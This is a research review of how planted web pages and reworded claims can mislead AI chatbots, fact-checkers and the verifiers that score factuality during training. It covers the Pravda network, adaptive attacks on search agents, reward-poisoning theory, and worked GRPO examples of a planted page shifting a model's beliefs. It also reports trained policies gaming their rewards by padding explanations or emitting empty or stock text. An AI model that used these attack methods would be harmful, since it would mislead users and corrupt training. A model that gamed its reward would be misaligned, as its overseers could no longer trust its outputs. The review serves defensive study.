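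Huang and colleagues report near-perfect success, including against rankers they had not used in training and a commercial model from Cohere. They count an attack as successful if the false document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. This is an easy target, but they also report that the false documents often ranked first. They ran these tests on fixed document collections. A public search engine also uses signals outside the text, such as links from other sites, and its operator actively looks for spam. The results therefore show that wording alone can get a false document ranked highly when ranking depends only on the text, but they leave open how much it helps on Google.

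Companies have long tried to influence those other signals through search engine optimization. A newer, related practice, *generative engine optimization*, aims to get a page cited in the answers of AI search tools. The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) describes companies publishing ranked lists that promote particular brands. Some also hide instructions that tell an AI assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. The lists are closer to evidence poisoning than the hidden instructions, which are prompt injection.

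eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. Google says this only clarifies rules that it already enforced. Commercial manipulation is evidently common enough to need a rule, but the people doing it have little reason to publish how often it works.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin propaganda in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea and found that it uses search engine optimization to make its pages more visible. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites directly. One of the English-language sites averaged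 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the network was publishing for AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether this worked. In March 2025 it published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity. The auditors chose 15 false claims the network had spread. They asked about each one neutrally (an "innocent" prompt), as if it were true (a "leading" prompt), and in a way meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation (a "malign" prompt), which sometimes included instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the falsehood, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

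When the auditors asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. In response to a neutral question, four chatbots repeated a claim that fighters of the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian military unit, had burned an effigy of Trump.

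Only 56 responses linked to one of the network's false stories, and some of these were debunks. The percentages imply that 151 responses repeated a falsehood, so at least 95 did so without linking to Pravda. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which may explain some of the gap. But the network mostly republishes claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have found them in the original source or another copy. The audit shows how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had spread, but not how often they did so because of Pravda.

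Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues responded to NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three asked about general claims that major media had widely debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine. The other five asked about details found only in Pravda's stories, for example whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

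| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | published March 2025 | tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Wording | neutral, leading and malign | yes-or-no questions |
| What counts as a failure | repeating the claim, even with a caveat | confirming the claim |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Responses linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The chatbots linked to Pravda almost as often in the second study as in the first, but confirmed its claims far less often. Planted pages therefore seem to have reached the chatbots at broadly similar rates, and most of the gap in confirmed claims probably comes from how the researchers asked and scored. NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts invited false answers, and it counted a claim as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated it with a warning. It did not publish separate results for its three kinds of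 prompt, so nobody can tell how many of the 151 falsehoods came from neutral questions. The second team also included three claims that were easy to check, and tested NewsGuard's examples after the audit had publicized them, when more debunking pages may have been online. The two studies shared at most four chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the choice of systems.

A verifier's task is closer to answering a neutral yes-or-no question than a leading one, so 5% is the more relevant figure for its final judgement. The share of links is more useful for estimating how often planted pages reach the evidence, though it misses pages that a chatbot read but did not cite.

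### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that Pravda appears in chatbots' answers because of *data voids*, topics with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists. Thirty-four answers cited the network, 14 to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the questions about details found only in Pravda's stories. None of the 96 answers to the general questions cited it. If 3.6 million articles had changed how chatbots answer questions about the war in general, the citations should have been more evenly spread across the questions.

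Gemini and ChatGPT never linked to Pravda, while Grok did so in six answers and Copilot in the other 28. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a falsehood. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the errors can't be traced to a planted page that the chatbot linked to. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out hallucination, but they consider it unlikely that several chatbots would invent the same answer.

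Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited Pravda without using it to support the falsehood, only one explicitly called the site a source of disinformation. About a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports". Under VeriScore's rule, such a conflict would make a true claim count as unsupported.

Information gaps and manipulation go together in evidence poisoning, although the study's title contrasts them. A data void explains why a false page reaches the top results, regardless of who put it there or why. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda doesn't target voids deliberately, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the topic. But an attacker who wanted to change a particular verdict would have good reason to look for a void first. The study does weaken the idea that volume alone can overcome good coverage of a topic.

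### One page about hot dogs

An attacker who finds a void needs very little material. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes creating a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he won an invented competition. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that by the next day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not.

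Germain's test was a demonstration rather than an audit, so it provides no success rate. He also chose a topic that was easy to dominate. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for it. No genuine page ranks technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, so none was likely to contradict him. Much the same was true of the invented concept in the test Southern describes.

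Chatbots have done better where genuine pages exist. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than ordinary search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. The test is more recent than both Pravda studies, but it doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because it used different claims and questions.

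The weaker performance of search engines should concern verifier developers. A chatbot can generate its own search queries, discard poor sources or rely on what it learned in training. VeriScore takes the raw results for a fixed query, so the judging model has to do all the filtering that the search engine fails to do.

Scam shopping sites, whose operators have a direct financial motive, already appear in chatbot answers. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including which websites sell a brand and whether it has regional sites. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the answers included risky sites 15% of the time with Perplexity, 8% with ChatGPT and 4% with Gemini. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, and others impersonated retailers that had gone out of business. Among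 the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away.

These figures measure how often doubtful pages reach an answer when nobody has planted them for a test. They don't measure how many of the sites were written for AI tools, or how many attempts failed. The problem appeared worst for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. A large shoe company has many genuine pages that compete with an impostor's, while a small one may have a single shop page and none for Belgium.

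### Attacks that learn from failure

Germain wrote one page and waited for results, but a more determined attacker could study the failures and try again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested this approach against search agents. Their method, CREO, keeps a pool of up to ten written strategies for misleading an agent. A language model compares the agent's reasoning in successful and failed attacks and drafts new strategies from the differences. CREO keeps those that perform well and discards near-duplicates unless they do better than the originals.

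The team tested five models (Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1) on 100 questions from each of three sets, over three rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they retested the agents after adding descriptions of the current attack strategies to the agents' instructions. For comparison, they ran AuthChain and a simpler attack, FactSwap, which replaces the answer in a genuine document with a different answer of the same type.

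They counted two kinds of success. In one, the agent accepts the forged document as valid evidence. In the other, which they call paralysis, the agent finds an irreconcilable conflict between documents and refuses to answer. The table separates them, using averages over the detailed results for all five models and three question sets:

| Attack | Accepts forgery, no warning (%) | Refuses, no warning (%) | Accepts forgery, warned (%) | Refuses, warned (%) |
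|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| AuthChain | 51 | 5 | 24 | 14 |
| CREO, first round | 27 | 48 | 17 | 44 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues add the two outcomes together, which puts CREO ahead of AuthChain by about 75% to 56% when agents aren't warned. But AuthChain got its forgery accepted nearly twice as often, and it still led when agents were warned. CREO's advantage comes entirely from making agents give up. Against a verifier, CREO would therefore produce more verdicts of "not enough evidence" and fewer false ones than AuthChain.

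The evidence that the attack keeps adapting is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After each warning, the next generation of strategies regained little of its lost effectiveness, 2.4 percentage points the first time and 4.7 the second. The first gain is small enough to be chance. Warnings also helped some models much more than others. In the first round on HotpotQA, the share of questions that GLM-5.1 answered correctly and without influence from the forgery rose from 30% to 82% with a warning, while DeepSeek-V3.2's share stayed at 11%. The warnings described the attacker's strategies, which a real defender would seldom know in such detail.

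All of these attacks ran on simulated search. The attacker knew each question, wrote a document for it and inserted the document into the sandbox's result list, and the system then re-ranked the list. CREO also learned from full records of the agent's reasoning. On the live web, an attacker would have to publish the page before the question was asked, wait for a search engine to index it, and learn from whatever the agent makes public. The experiments measure what a skilled attacker could do once a page is in the search results, but not how often a page would get there.

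### Which claims are within reach

Genuine pages that address a claim directly are its best protection, even when the broader subject is well known. Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots about alleged US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a well-known subject. The chatbots didn't cite Pravda when the questions were general, but they did when asked about details that no other outlet had covered.

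VeriScore searches separately for every obscure detail, even in an answer about a famous company. Many of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators found inconclusive probably each fall into a small data void. The attacker's difficulty is predicting which of these details a model will mention.

New claims are vulnerable to poisoning at first because debunking takes time. The Pravda article about the burned effigy was dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later. Few pages may therefore contradict a falsehood about a recent event in its first days, even if the subject later attracts wide coverage. A snapshot or a set of pages saved then would preserve the imbalance.

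A commercially valuable search term attracts manipulators, but it also attracts competitors and owners who want their own pages at the top. The easiest targets are subjects that almost nobody but the attacker cares about, such as a discontinued product.

Nvidia's founding year is at the other extreme. So many established pages correctly give 1993 that a false page would have difficulty reaching the top ten, let alone displacing every correct page from it.

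## What does a model learn when poisoned verdicts set its reward?

If planted pages reach the verifier's evidence during training, the reward formulas show which way they would push the policy. The closest experiments trained models on mathematics, code and access rules, using faulty verifiers but no planted pages. Any conclusion about a poisoned factuality reward is therefore an inference from those results and the reward formulas.

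### Eight answers to one prompt

The policy writes eight short histories of Nvidia, each containing ten claims. Six histories correctly give the founding year as 1993, and two give 1995. Each history also has one error unrelated to the founding.

If the verifier judges every claim correctly and the reward is the share of supported claims, the 1993 answers get 0.9 and the 1995 answers get 0.8. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.043. GRPO therefore gives each 1993 answer an advantage of about +0.58 and each 1995 answer about −1.73, so the update makes "1995" less probable.

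Suppose planted pages make 1995 look supported, while the verifier still accepts 1993. All eight answers earn 0.9, so every advantage is zero. The policy doesn't learn the falsehood from this group, but it is no longer penalized for it either. The same thing happens if the planted pages only make the verifier refute the true year, because all eight answers then earn 0.8.

The advantages change sign only if the verifier makes both errors. The 1993 answers then receive a reward of 0.8 and the 1995 answers 0.9, for advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. These rewards push the policy towards 1995 as strongly as correct verdicts would have pushed it away. A single page that gives the year as 1995 could cause both errors, because it supports one claim and contradicts the other.

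The attack also works only if the policy already produces 1995 sometimes. If all eight answers in a group are 1993, refuting that year lowers every reward equally and has no effect on training. A policy that produces 1995 in 1% of its answers will include it at least once in about 8% of groups of eight. If only one answer in a group is 1995, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, so a rare falsehood spreads slowly at first and then faster.

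If the planted pages are removed late in training, when 99% of the model's answers are the false 1995, about 92% of groups contain no true answer for the corrected verifier to reward.

### When the other claims vary

Real answers also differ in their other claims. Suppose that each of the other nine claims is independently correct 90% of the time. In a large group with the same three-to-one split between 1993 and 1995, correct verdicts give the 1993 answers an average advantage of about +0.25 and the 1995 answers about −0.75. Both are less than half the size of the earlier values, because most of the variation in reward now comes from the other nine claims.

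If we compare one 1993 answer with one 1995 answer, the true one scores higher 67% of the time, they tie 22% of the time, and the false one scores higher 11% of the time. Poisoning both verdicts swaps the first and last figures, so the false answer scores higher 67% of the time.

Longer answers weaken the effect further. The Llama model trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made roughly 40 claims per answer, about two-thirds of them supported. With those figures, the average advantages shrink to about +0.08 and −0.25, or −0.08 and +0.25 after a full reversal.

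Poisoned verdicts always favour the same answer, whereas the unrelated errors favour 1993 in one group and 1995 in the next. The poison's effect can therefore accumulate if many prompts raise the same fact. In a training set of about 4,000 questions, few facts are likely to come up often, and a single corrupted verdict in one long answer may have almost no effect.

The effect of a poisoned verdict also depends on the version of GRPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward stays small. In an answer with 40 claims, one verdict changes their precision term by about 0.024. Their relevance term adds 0.1 when a judge prefers the answer, about as much as four verdicts would.

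### The binary reward

The unrelated error plays a different part under the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. If a retrieved passage contradicts it, all eight answers earn 0 and the group teaches nothing, with or without poison. Suppose instead that no passage mentions it, and that the verifier catches every contradiction about the founding year. The result then depends on which passages it reads:

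| Passages about the founding year | Reward for 1993 | Reward for 1995 | Advantage for 1993 | Advantage for 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine only | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Genuine and planted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted only | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

One planted passage therefore removes the whole reward for a true answer, but the false answer gains an advantage only if the verifier reads no genuine passage about the year. A more lenient verifier, like GPT-4o in the ADMIT tests, might miss the contradiction.

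When genuine and planted passages appear together, a strict verifier rewards leaving out the disputed fact. If one of the eight answers omits the founding year, it alone earns 1 and gets an advantage of +2.65, while the others get −0.38. The policy learns to stop mentioning the year. Precision has a milder form of the same bias, since an answer without the year has eight of nine claims supported and earns 0.89, while one with a refuted year earns 0.8. Even with clean evidence, training on the binary reward more than halved the number of claims in the Qwen model's biographies, so policies seem to learn omission easily.

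Other errors weaken the binary reward by leaving some groups with no rewarded answer. If each of the other nine claims has a 10% chance of drawing a contradiction, only 39% of answers get through those nine without one. With correct verdicts on the year, about 5% of groups contain no rewarded answer. After a full reversal, 38% do, because only the two 1995 answers can earn a reward. Those two still each get an average advantage of about +0.80 across all groups.

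### Random errors and chosen ones

An ordinary verifier also makes mistakes, and training can survive a surprising number of them if they fall at random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model this for binary rewards. Let $R^*$ be the reward that a perfect verifier would give and $\tilde{R}$ the one that the policy receives. The false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns 1, and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that a right answer earns 0. On average,

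$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. Right answers still get more, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, so the policy learns in the same direction more slowly.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call the factor in front of $R^*$ the verifier's $J$. They describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which a policy improves when $J$ is positive, stays the same when $J$ is zero, and collapses when $J$ is negative.

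The Nvidia example applies this formula to a single fact. If the verdicts are always correct, $J = 1$. If the verifier always accepts 1995 but never rejects 1993, then $\rho_0 = 1$ and $\rho_1 = 0$, so $J = 0$ and the reward no longer favors 1993 over 1995. If it always accepts 1995 and always rejects 1993, $J = -1$ and the reward favors 1995.

ADMIT's success rates can be converted in the same way. Half of its claims were originally supported and half refuted. If those verdicts were right, an attack that reverses a share $s$ of them gives $J = 1 - 2s$. The attack succeeded 50% of the time on average with one planted passage among ten, which makes $J$ about zero, and 75% of the time with five, which makes it about −0.5. This inference is rough because it leaves out verdicts of "not enough information" and because the average mixes claims that the attack reversed completely with others that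 it didn't affect. The ADMIT attacker also wrote separate passages for each claim, whereas an attack on training would need the same pages to make the verifier reject the truth and accept the falsehood.

### Two corrections, and what they miss

If the two error rates are known, a developer can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues offer two methods. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with

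$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R}-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

At the rates above, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The division also magnifies random variation in the reward when the verifier is inaccurate.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It multiplies the update from an accepted answer by $\rho_1$ (here 0.2) and the update from a rejected one by $\rho_1 - 1$ (here −0.8). These weights average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the policy improves by moving away from its wrong answers. A developer can estimate $\rho_1$ during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model and counting how many rejections it overturns.

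Both methods only shift and stretch a two-valued reward, and GRPO's usual normalization would undo that change. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalization and use the corrected values directly as the weights in the update.

Four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on mathematics. The forward correction, using an estimated error rate, raised their average scores on six tests by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over an uncorrected rule-based checker. Every model averaged lower with a language model as the only judge than with the rule-based checker. Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.7% with the language model judge, down from 12.6% before training.

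These corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every prompt and answer, but an attacker can concentrate errors on one topic. Suppose that training uses 10,000 verdicts and poisoning reverses the 20 about Nvidia's founding. The average error rates barely change, so the developer keeps using 0.1 and 0.2. The backward correction then gives the false answers a reward of 1.29 and the true ones −0.14. Without the correction, the false answers would earn 1 more than the true ones; with it, they earn 1.43 more.

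Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and derive the part that the forward correction misses:

$$\mathbb{E}[wG \mid R^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid R^*]\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid R^*] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, G \mid R^*).$$

Here $w$ is the weight on an answer and $G$ is the direction of policy change that would make that answer more likely. The correction handles the first term. The covariance is zero when errors occur at random across answers, but not when they depend on the answers' content. With a planted page, the answer's content determines whether the error occurs, so almost all the harm comes from the covariance.

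Their own test of uneven errors gave encouraging results. The verifier's false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, while its false-positive rate was fixed at 20%. Training without a correction lowered a model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with either correction raised it to between 31% and 32%. But the test did not vary the false-positive rate, and false positives are the more worrying errors here. The model could also learn the same mathematics from answers in the formats that the verifier judged more accurately.

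Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that comes closer to poisoning. Zhu's team replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced, which rewarded the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make. The forward correction failed even when they supplied the true error rates. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

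### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the training experiments that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, one of those where wrong rewards did the least harm, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts for $J = 0$. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

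Far fewer errors can do more damage if the policy learns to trigger them. In the arithmetic experiments that the survey describes, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the verifier instead wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time. The loss in accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the policy already produced it before training.

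Policies have also learned to exploit triggers that nobody planted. One policy, trained against a language-model judge that too readily rewarded signs of reasoning, wrote little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed when the judge returned only right or wrong, mostly because the policy learned that empty answers could pass.

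A planted page also creates a trigger, but a much narrower one. Saying 1995 raises the policy's reward only when a prompt asks about Nvidia, whereas saying "python" raised it on every question. Poisoning is therefore likely to leave the policy with one false belief, without a collapse that would alert the developer. The tolerance for random errors doesn't apply to poisoned verdicts either. A policy can learn a mathematical method from the 60% of questions that the verifier judges correctly and apply it to the other 40%, but it can't learn when Nvidia was founded from correct verdicts about Intel.

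*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most closely observed of these experiments. The team trained a small model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. The system followed explicit rules over ten features, such as the user's role, so a program could calculate exactly which features had mattered. The team trained the model on the verdicts of various faulty verifiers and also scored every answer with that program.

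One of the faulty verifiers checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing too many. In the first run, the trained model's score from this verifier reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing 7.5 features on average instead of 6. Models trained on the exact reward reached 0.84 and 0.91.

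When a verifier checked only the final decision, the model almost immediately stopped learning from its rewards, because every answer got the decision right. In 137 of 150 steps, all rewards in the group were equal. False support causes the same loss of training signal in the Nvidia example.

Errors that left the ranking of answers mostly intact did little harm. One verifier used an outdated copy of the rules that lacked one rule, and models trained with it still scored 0.88 and 0.84. This result is only partly reassuring about targeted attacks, because an average over many decisions can hide damage to the few that the missing rule governs. In a later test on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad had the highest combined score, though it still cited nearly every feature.

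Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated answers did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. In the Nvidia group, false support and false refutation are equally harmful on their own. Over a whole training run they may differ, because a policy can learn to produce answers that get undeserved approval, while undeserved rejection mostly wastes effort. The evidence is mixed, however. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of primary-school mathematics problems in which random false negatives did more damage than false positives. When they repeated their own work with other software and models, the ratio rose to 3.2, but with an error range of 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the padding verifier also shrank from 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10, and they couldn't identify why.

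### When poisoning a reward is feasible

In a separate line of theory, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies when an attacker can steer a learner by changing its rewards while keeping the total size of the changes reasonable. The paper covers *linear Markov decision processes*, in which a learner moves through a series of states and chooses an action in each, and both the rewards and the next states depend linearly on a set of features. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can alter each reward before it reaches the learner.

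An attack counts as feasible if the learner follows the attacker's target policy in nearly all of $T$ episodes while the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$. The average change per episode must therefore shrink as $T$ grows. This is possible only if the attacker can leave the rewards for the target behaviour as they are and change rewards only when the learner does something else.

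Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether such an attack exists by looking for altered rewards that make the target action better than every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$ in every state the target policy visits. Rewards for the target actions must not change, and the altered rewards must stay within a fixed size limit. If the largest achievable margin, $\epsilon^*$, is above zero, the attack is feasible against any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. If $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, the problem is "intrinsically robust", meaning that at least some standard learners resist every attack that involves little tampering, even without special defences.

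Overlap between the claims in different answers is one thing that limits the effect of poisoning. An attacker who gets a claim about Nvidia's headquarters refuted lowers the reward of the 1993 answers, but also that of every 1995 answer that makes the same claim.

We can treat the Nvidia example as a single decision between 1993, which truly earns 0.9, and 1995, which truly earns 0.8. If the attacker can change only verdicts about the year, getting 1993 refuted lowers its reward to 0.8, which ties with 1995 and gives a margin of zero. Under the binary reward, lowering the reward for 1993 can also produce a tie at best, because 1995 truly earns 0, the lowest possible score. To make 1995 win, the attacker must also raise its reward and keep raising it for as long as the policy gives that answer, so the founding year is robust by this theory's measure.

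That conclusion does not carry over to evidence poisoning, because the theory counts each altered reward as added effort for the attacker, whereas a planted page takes the same effort whether the verifier reads it once or ten thousand times. In other respects the theory overestimates the attacker's power, since an attacker on the open web can't watch the training or set any reward directly. It also assumes a no-regret learner in a linear setting, and a language model trained with GRPO may not be one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that their test separated easy from hard targets in standard reinforcement learning environments after they approximated these as linear, but they caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original environments.

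### Wording that earns approval

A verdict depends on a claim's wording as well as its content. If two answers state the same fact and the verifier approves it in only one, GRPO makes that answer's wording more likely. This happens even if the policy has no information about the verifier or its evidence.

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, measured how much an attacker can achieve by changing only the wording of the claim, without planting any pages. The attacker might replace familiar words with rare ones, refer to a person indirectly, bury the main point in background detail, or add double negatives. Some of these changes mislead the search, others confuse the model that judges the evidence, and others turn a simple claim into one that takes several steps to check.

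A language model writes a new version of the claim and submits it to a stand-in fact-checker. Other components then compare the verdicts and explanations, check that the meaning has survived, and decide what to try next. The team applied this to 1,642 claims that were known to be true or false and tested the results on three fact-checkers that search the web. The last column gives the best result for simple misspellings and character swaps:

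| Fact-checker | Accuracy on original claims (%) | Accuracy on reworded claims (%) | Attack success (%) | Best simple attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 18.8 | 12.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 31.4 | 8.9 |

DEFAME lost 25 percentage points, the most of the three. Part of the loss may come from rewording that changed the claims' meaning. In the final scoring, a reworded claim only had to avoid contradicting the original, not be equivalent to it, although people checked the borderline cases. Another of the attack's tactics, adding a condition or a note of doubt, can also change what a sentence asserts.

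Ou and colleagues trained no policy, but their procedure resembles reinforcement learning in that it tries many versions of a claim and keeps those the verifier misjudges. Unlike a factuality reward, it also checks that each version preserves the original meaning. When they switched this check off during the search, 43.3% of the stand-in's verdicts still flipped, but only 23.1% of the claims counted as successful attacks, so nearly half of the flips came from claims whose meaning had changed too much. A policy under the same pressure but without the check might therefore drift towards vague or heavily qualified claims instead of learning to reword the original falsehood so that it passes.

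Planted pages could add to this pressure. VeriScore uses each claim word for word as a search query, so one phrasing of the 1995 claim might retrieve the attacker's pages while another misses them. Suppose this happens to the two false answers in the group of eight, and the verifier still accepts 1993. Seven answers get a reward of 0.9 and an advantage of +0.38, while the false answer whose wording missed the planted pages gets a reward of 0.8 and an advantage of −2.65. Training would then remove the phrasings the attacker failed to anticipate and keep the ones that match the planted pages.

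The attacker would no longer have to guess the policy's wording as precisely, because that wording would be moving towards the attacker's. This feedback effect is an inference. VeriScore's extraction step would weaken the effect, because it rewrites sentences before the search and the policy can influence the query only through wording that survives the rewrite.

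## How practical is it to poison a verifier used in training?

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the evidence behind a factuality reward while training a model on that reward. Researchers have tested only separate parts of such an attack. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the evidence that verifiers read in the GPE benchmark but didn't train a model on the verdicts. Any estimate of how practical the whole attack would be has to combine such results with what developers have published about their training runs.

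### The nearest experiment

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *SOAR*. They used GRPO to train language models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and answer factual questions. In one test, they corrupted 5% of the training questions by replacing the correct retrieved evidence with misleading text. They picked obscure questions that the model could already answer from memory.

The main part of the reward stayed accurate, because it compared each final answer with an answer key. A smaller part checked whether the answer matched the source the model claimed to have used. An answer copied from the misleading text could therefore earn the smaller part but not the main one.

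Training on the corrupted data made the models rely less on what they retrieved. With Search-R1, an earlier training method, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 37.6%. The share of answers that a GPT-5.6 Sol judge found to have no basis in the retrieved text rose from 16.1% to 18.2%. The SOAR method held up better, with accuracy falling from 44.8% to 42.9% and unfounded answers rising from 4.1% to 4.4%. (The accuracy figures match the team's larger model and the others its smaller one, so they don't describe a single model.)

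In this experiment, the policy read the false text, and the reward penalized it for accepting that text. A poisoned factuality reward would instead give the policy a higher reward for agreeing with a planted page it never saw. The result suggests that corrupting one training example in 20 can change a policy's general behavior, but it doesn't show whether a policy would learn a particular falsehood. Huang, Tang and colleagues leave deliberate misinformation to future work.

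### Where published training runs get their evidence

In some training runs, poisoned evidence can't affect how answers are graded. According to *EchoSpec* (2026), developers typically train search agents such as Search-R1 on questions with known answers, using a fixed index of Wikipedia. A false page in that index could mislead the agent, but it couldn't change the known answers used to grade it.

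Long answers have no answer key, so developers need a verifier to score them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that earlier projects scored a batch of answers once, with tools such as FActScore, and used the scores to build preference pairs. The table also includes the two reinforcement learning runs that took their evidence from Google.

| Training run | Evidence behind the reward | When planted text must be in place |
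|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 and similar agents | None, because an answer key sets the reward | Planted text can't change the reward |
| Earlier preference training with FActScore | Wikipedia | Before the developer copies Wikipedia |
| Li and colleagues' checks before training | Wikipedia, as of July 2025 | Before the July 2025 copy |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Up to ten Google results per prompt, saved in advance | Before the developer collects the pages |
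| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Live Google results | When the verifier searches for the claim |

The design of the saved-page run both helps and hinders an attacker. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google for the reference answer to each prompt, not for their policy's output. They dropped every prompt for which they retrieved fewer than three pages, because verification is unreliable with so little evidence. This rule also removes some of the obscure subjects on which planted pages rank most easily. But planted pages count towards the three, so an attacker who publishes enough false pages on an obscure subject could keep its prompt in the training set.

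A page that gets into the saved set competes with at most nine others. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant chunks from these pages for the verifier to read. The same pages are used for up to four passes through the prompts, even if the originals have since disappeared from the web. The verifier is instructed to mark as an error anything that contradicts "the world knowledge shown in the search results". It isn't asked to consider whether a source is trustworthy, although the team does ask for this in the instructions for its VeriScore baseline.

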